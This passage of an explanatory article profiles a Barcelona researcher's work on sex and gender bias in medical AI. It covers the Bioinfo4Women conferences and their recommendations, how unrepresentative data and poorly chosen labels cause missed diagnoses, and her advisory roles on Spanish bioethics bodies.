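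This does not show a rise from the 63.4% who approved of AI in 2021. CEDMO asked about ChatGPT, and only people who had tried it were asked whether it was useful, while PAICE asked all its respondents about AI in general. A person can find ChatGPT useful and still object to a program that rejects job applicants. The surveys also covered different countries and age ranges, with CEDMO including teenagers from 15.

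The differences between countries look more durable. CEDMO found the most scepticism in France and Germany, which were also among the more sceptical in 2021. In another later poll, YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, France was the only country where more people expected AI to harm the European economy (36%) than to help it (22%). Spaniards were the most hopeful, with 39% expecting a benefit and 21% harm.

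Low confidence may also have lasted. CESSDA, a consortium of European social science data archives, describes a newer panel study that found widespread awareness of AI but limited confidence and practical use. None of these surveys repeats the PAICE wording, so they can't show whether approval of AI has changed since June 2021.

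## Bias in health AI: publications, committee work and public statements

The citizens' survey closed on 15 June 2021. The next day, Bioinfo4Women ended a three-month series of events in Barcelona on a narrower problem, the risk that AI in health care works less well for one sex or gender than for another. Sex means biological attributes such as hormones and chromosomes, and gender means social roles and identity. Both can affect health. A drug may act differently in women than in men, and a woman's work or family duties may affect how soon she sees a doctor.

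In *Raising awareness of sex and gender bias in artificial intelligence and health* (2023), Buslón, Cortés and colleagues describe the series and the recommendations they drew from it. Cortés is the second of five authors.

### The conferences and their recommendations

Bioinfo4Women and the La Caixa Foundation, a large Spanish charity, organised nine events that people could attend in person or online. Seminars and round tables in April and May covered personalised medicine and AI. Invited experts also met in two closed workshops, with 30 people at the first and 28 at the second. The experts included biomedical researchers, engineers, sociologists, lawyers, journalists and policymakers.

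The workshops used design thinking, a method in which small groups develop solutions to people's needs. Each group chose three challenges and presented its ideas to the others. Buslón and colleagues then sorted the ideas under four headings: lack of data, social impact and awareness, biases in AI, and regulation. They seem to have used the same headings to collect the answers, so the headings may reflect the organisers' views as much as the experts'.

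Some of the ideas were specific. The European Medicines Agency and the drug industry's European federation should put sex and gender on their data collection forms, using standard terms. Journals should require study designs that take both into account. Developers should have a catalogue of known biases to check against. The final recommendations are broader:

| Audience | Recommendations include |
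|---|---|
| AI practitioners and universities | Teach how sex and gender matter in research; measure bias in data and models; follow common standards for collecting data |
| Industry | Use certification; balance datasets; document how systems work and where they apply |
| Civil society | Learn about AI; demand evidence and transparency; protect vulnerable groups |
| Policymakers | Set up public certification; fund research on AI, gender and diversity; inform the public |

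Few people would object to any of the recommendations in the table, which is also its weakness. Buslón and colleagues don't rank them, estimate their cost or report how many of the 58 experts supported each one. The experts were volunteers, mostly from western Europe, who had agreed to spend a day on the subject, so their agreement is weak evidence that the measures would work. Each workshop had four groups of five or six people, which leaves at least six experts unaccounted for at the first workshop and at least four at the second.

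Buslón and colleagues call the series large-scale but give no audience figures, so its reach is hard to judge. They did not test whether it changed what anyone knew or did, and they acknowledge limited reach and skewed perspectives in a single sentence. The best evidence of influence is that the Catalan Parliament invited Bioinfo4Women to present the conclusions, and that the programme co-wrote a study on auditing datasets for the European Parliament's science and technology panel.

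### How missing data leads to missed diagnoses

Cortés's colleagues had already explained the underlying problem in a review of the field, *Sex and gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence* (Cirillo, Catuara-Solarz et al., 2020). Cortés is not among its eleven authors, but three of her four co-authors on the 2023 article are. Bioinfo4Women promoted the review together with the Women's Brain Project, a non-profit organisation, according to BSC-CNS's *Los sesgos de género y sexo convierten la inteligencia artificial*.

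One of the review's examples is Parkinson's disease. Researchers are developing programs that detect it from phone and sensor data, including recordings of how people walk, the kind of data Cortés had collected with the i-Walker. In one such study, only 18.6% of the participants were women. Men with Parkinson's more often have rigid muscles, while women more often have involuntary movements and depression. A program that learns mainly from men may therefore recognise men's symptoms better than women's.

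An invented example shows how this can happen without any prejudice on the developers' part. Suppose they have data on 1,000 people with Parkinson's and must choose between two programs. Program A relies mainly on rigidity and detects the disease in 90% of men and 60% of women. Program B uses a wider range of symptoms and detects it in 80% of both. If 18.6% of the patients are women, A detects 844 cases and B detects 800, so the developers choose A, even though it misses 40% of women. In a representative sample, where about 40% of the patients are women, A would detect only 780 cases and B would be the better choice.

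Cirillo and colleagues describe the Parkinson's case as a risk and do not report a program that failed in this way. The evidence from ordinary medicine is firmer. Women clear the sleeping pill zolpidem more slowly than men, which exposes them to more side effects. The US drug regulator changed its dosing advice for women in 2013, about twenty years after approving the drug.

Besides collecting data on more women, developers have to decide what share of the data should come from women. Buslón and colleagues want training data to mirror the population, but they also want companies to balance their datasets. For Parkinson's, mirroring the population would give about 40% women, while balancing would presumably give 50%. Mirroring makes sense if the aim is to miss as few patients as possible overall. Balancing gives the smaller group more weight, which may be fairer but can somewhat reduce accuracy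 for the larger one.

### Where Cortés locates the bias

In November 2022, Cortés and Rementeria discussed their work on a podcast, and UOC, an online university based in Barcelona, published the transcript (UOC, 2022). Rementeria said that Cortés coordinated Bioinfo4Women's research on bias with another researcher, apparently Cirillo. Cortés said that she and her colleagues had not kept the European observatory going after AI4EU ended in 2021.

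Cortés argued mainly that the bias is in the data, in the world and in ourselves, and that people should stop thinking of AI itself as biased. She thought AI could help reduce inequality with the right tools and good practice, and she saw many possibilities for it in medicine.

She traces part of the problem to the history of drug research. Sáez (2024), in *Es pot crear una intel·ligència artificial ètica i responsable?* in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*, reports Cortés's view that clinical trials excluded women until a few decades ago and that earlier laboratory work used only male animals. This is broadly right but overstated. Cirillo and colleagues describe a strong focus on men rather than a complete exclusion of women, and say women are still likely to be under-represented, especially in early trials. Part of the reason was that rules meant to avoid harm in pregnancy kept women of childbearing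 age out of research.

A larger problem for Cortés's claim is that better data would not remove every bias. Cirillo and colleagues list six sources of bias, and the absence of some groups from the data is only one of them. They also say that an algorithm can introduce bias even when the training data is not at fault.

Developers can, for example, choose the wrong thing to predict. One commercial program estimated how much care patients needed from how much their care had cost. Less is spent on people who have trouble getting care, however ill they are, so the program discriminated by race. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have solved this, because their records would have had the same misleading costs.

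The labels in the data can also be wrong. Women are diagnosed with depression more often than men, perhaps partly because the questionnaires cover symptoms that are more common in women. A program trained on those diagnoses would learn to overlook depressed men, even if half the patients in its data were male. Measuring devices can add errors too. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to estimate oxygen in the blood, have had errors that varied with sex and skin colour.

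Cortés addresses part of this objection. On the podcast she warned that more data is not necessarily better, and said developers should look for bias throughout design and development. She recommended mixed teams, constant supervision and listening to under-represented groups. She also suggested comparing the decisions of people and machines to see where each does better, and using the results to improve the other.

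That comparison would miss errors that people and machines share. If doctors overlook depression in men, a program trained on their diagnoses will repeat the error, and its results will match theirs. Researchers would need an independent check, such as following patients to see who became ill. Cortés did not discuss the choice of labels or targets on the podcast or in *Ara*, although representative data helps least with bias from those choices.

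### One hospital and many groups

Cortés gave the example of a program trained on unrepresentative data from a single hospital. That hospital's patients come from particular neighbourhoods and have particular incomes, so the program may work badly at a hospital across the city. A hospital that buys such a program can test it on its own patients' records before using it.

She used the example to explain intersectionality, the idea that characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and class combine to affect people in ways that each alone does not. Cirillo and colleagues cite a better example, a commercial facial recognition system that performed poorly on dark-skinned women because most test images showed white men. A developer who checked only the average for women, or only the average for dark-skinned people, could have underestimated the problem.

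Buslón and colleagues want biomedical research to take account of eight characteristics: sex, gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, place of residence, socio-economic situation, disability and age. Even if each had only two categories, there would be 256 combinations, and a study of 1,000 patients would have an average of about four people in each. No ordinary medical dataset can represent every combination well. Developers therefore have to decide which groups are most at risk from an error and test those separately, but the 2023 recommendations do not help them choose the groups.

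More recent evidence supports Cortés's warning about quantity. Agencia SINC's *Los nuevos modelos de IA todavía reproducen estereotipos raciales y de género* describes a study in which researchers asked two reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) to invent patients with common illnesses. The models often reproduced racial and gender stereotypes. Companies train such models on enormous amounts of text, so neither more text nor better reasoning has solved the problem. Inventing a patient is different from diagnosing one, so the result doesn't show how often real patients would get worse advice.

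Bias has become a more urgent question as hospitals adopt AI. In a position paper for a working group of the Spanish Society of Epidemiology, Obón Azuara, Gil Borrelli and colleagues (2026) say that AI already influences medical decisions in hundreds of hospitals.

### What a doctor needs to know

In *Ara*, Cortés imagined being a doctor whose AI program gives an 88% probability that a patient has a tumour. The doctor has doubts. Withholding treatment could leave a cancer to grow, while treating a healthy person would cause needless side effects. She argued that such programs need documentation that anyone can understand, explaining how they reach their results and what their limits are.

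Doctors usually have a third choice, such as a biopsy or another scan, but they may still use the score to decide who gets one. They need to know whether 88% means the same for everyone. Suppose 88 of every 100 men with that score have a tumour, but only 70 of every 100 women. A doctor who trusts the number will be too confident that a woman with that score has a tumour. This difference would appear in a table of the program's results by sex, but not in general documentation about how the program works.

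Cortés had said on the podcast that a developer, a doctor and a patient each need a different explanation. She also noted that many machine-learning methods are not "black boxes", and that older, simpler ones still work for some tasks. This is useful for hospitals because a simple program whose errors a doctor can see may be safer than a slightly more accurate one whose errors nobody can explain.

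Her concern with openness extends to personal data. In *Ara* she gave the example of a self-driving car, where more sensors help the car react faster and more reliably but also collect private information about the people inside, which hackers could steal. She asked who keeps the data that public infrastructure collects, who reuses it and for what purpose. When a host on the podcast asked whether citizens should have a say in auditing algorithms, Cortés said they should be more involved, but would first need to know more and be more willing to take part.

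### Advising public bodies

Cortés also advises on these questions as a member of the Spanish Bioethics Committee, which writes non-binding reports and recommendations for the national and regional governments. The committee also sets general principles for codes of good research practice and represents Spain in international bioethics bodies. It issues its reports collectively, so they are not evidence of Cortés's own views.

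Research ethics committees, rather than this committee, approve individual studies. Cortés needed their approval for trials during her doctorate. On the podcast, she said they ask which personal data the researchers will collect and why, where and for how long they will keep it, and who will see it. She also said there was now more emphasis on balanced datasets.

Protecting patients' privacy can conflict with checking for bias. Privacy rules push researchers to collect as little personal information as possible, but they need to know patients' ethnicity to check whether a program works equally well across ethnic groups. The EU's AI Act partly resolves this by letting developers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

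The minister renewed Cortés's term in July 2026. The philosopher Juan Carlos Siurana, then the committee's president, also stayed on as a member, according to Redacción Médica's *Sanidad mantiene a tres médicos en el Comité de Bioética* (2026). The new members include Mariano Casado, a doctor from Extremadura who had won the most support among the regional governments' candidates, according to Región Digital's *Médico extremeño Mariano Casado, nuevo representante autonómico en Comité Bioética España* (2026).

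Her place on IMPaCT's ethics commission is closer to her research on bias. Precision medicine tries to fit treatment to a person's genes, medical history and lifestyle, so it depends on large collections of data, and any group missing from them may benefit less. CCCB listed the role in July 2023. The Comité de Bioética de España's profile of her refers only to advisory work on evaluation committees and ELSEC working groups, without naming IMPaCT, so it is unclear whether she still holds the role. BSC coordinates IMPaCT's data science programme, so she was advising on a project in which her employer had a large part.
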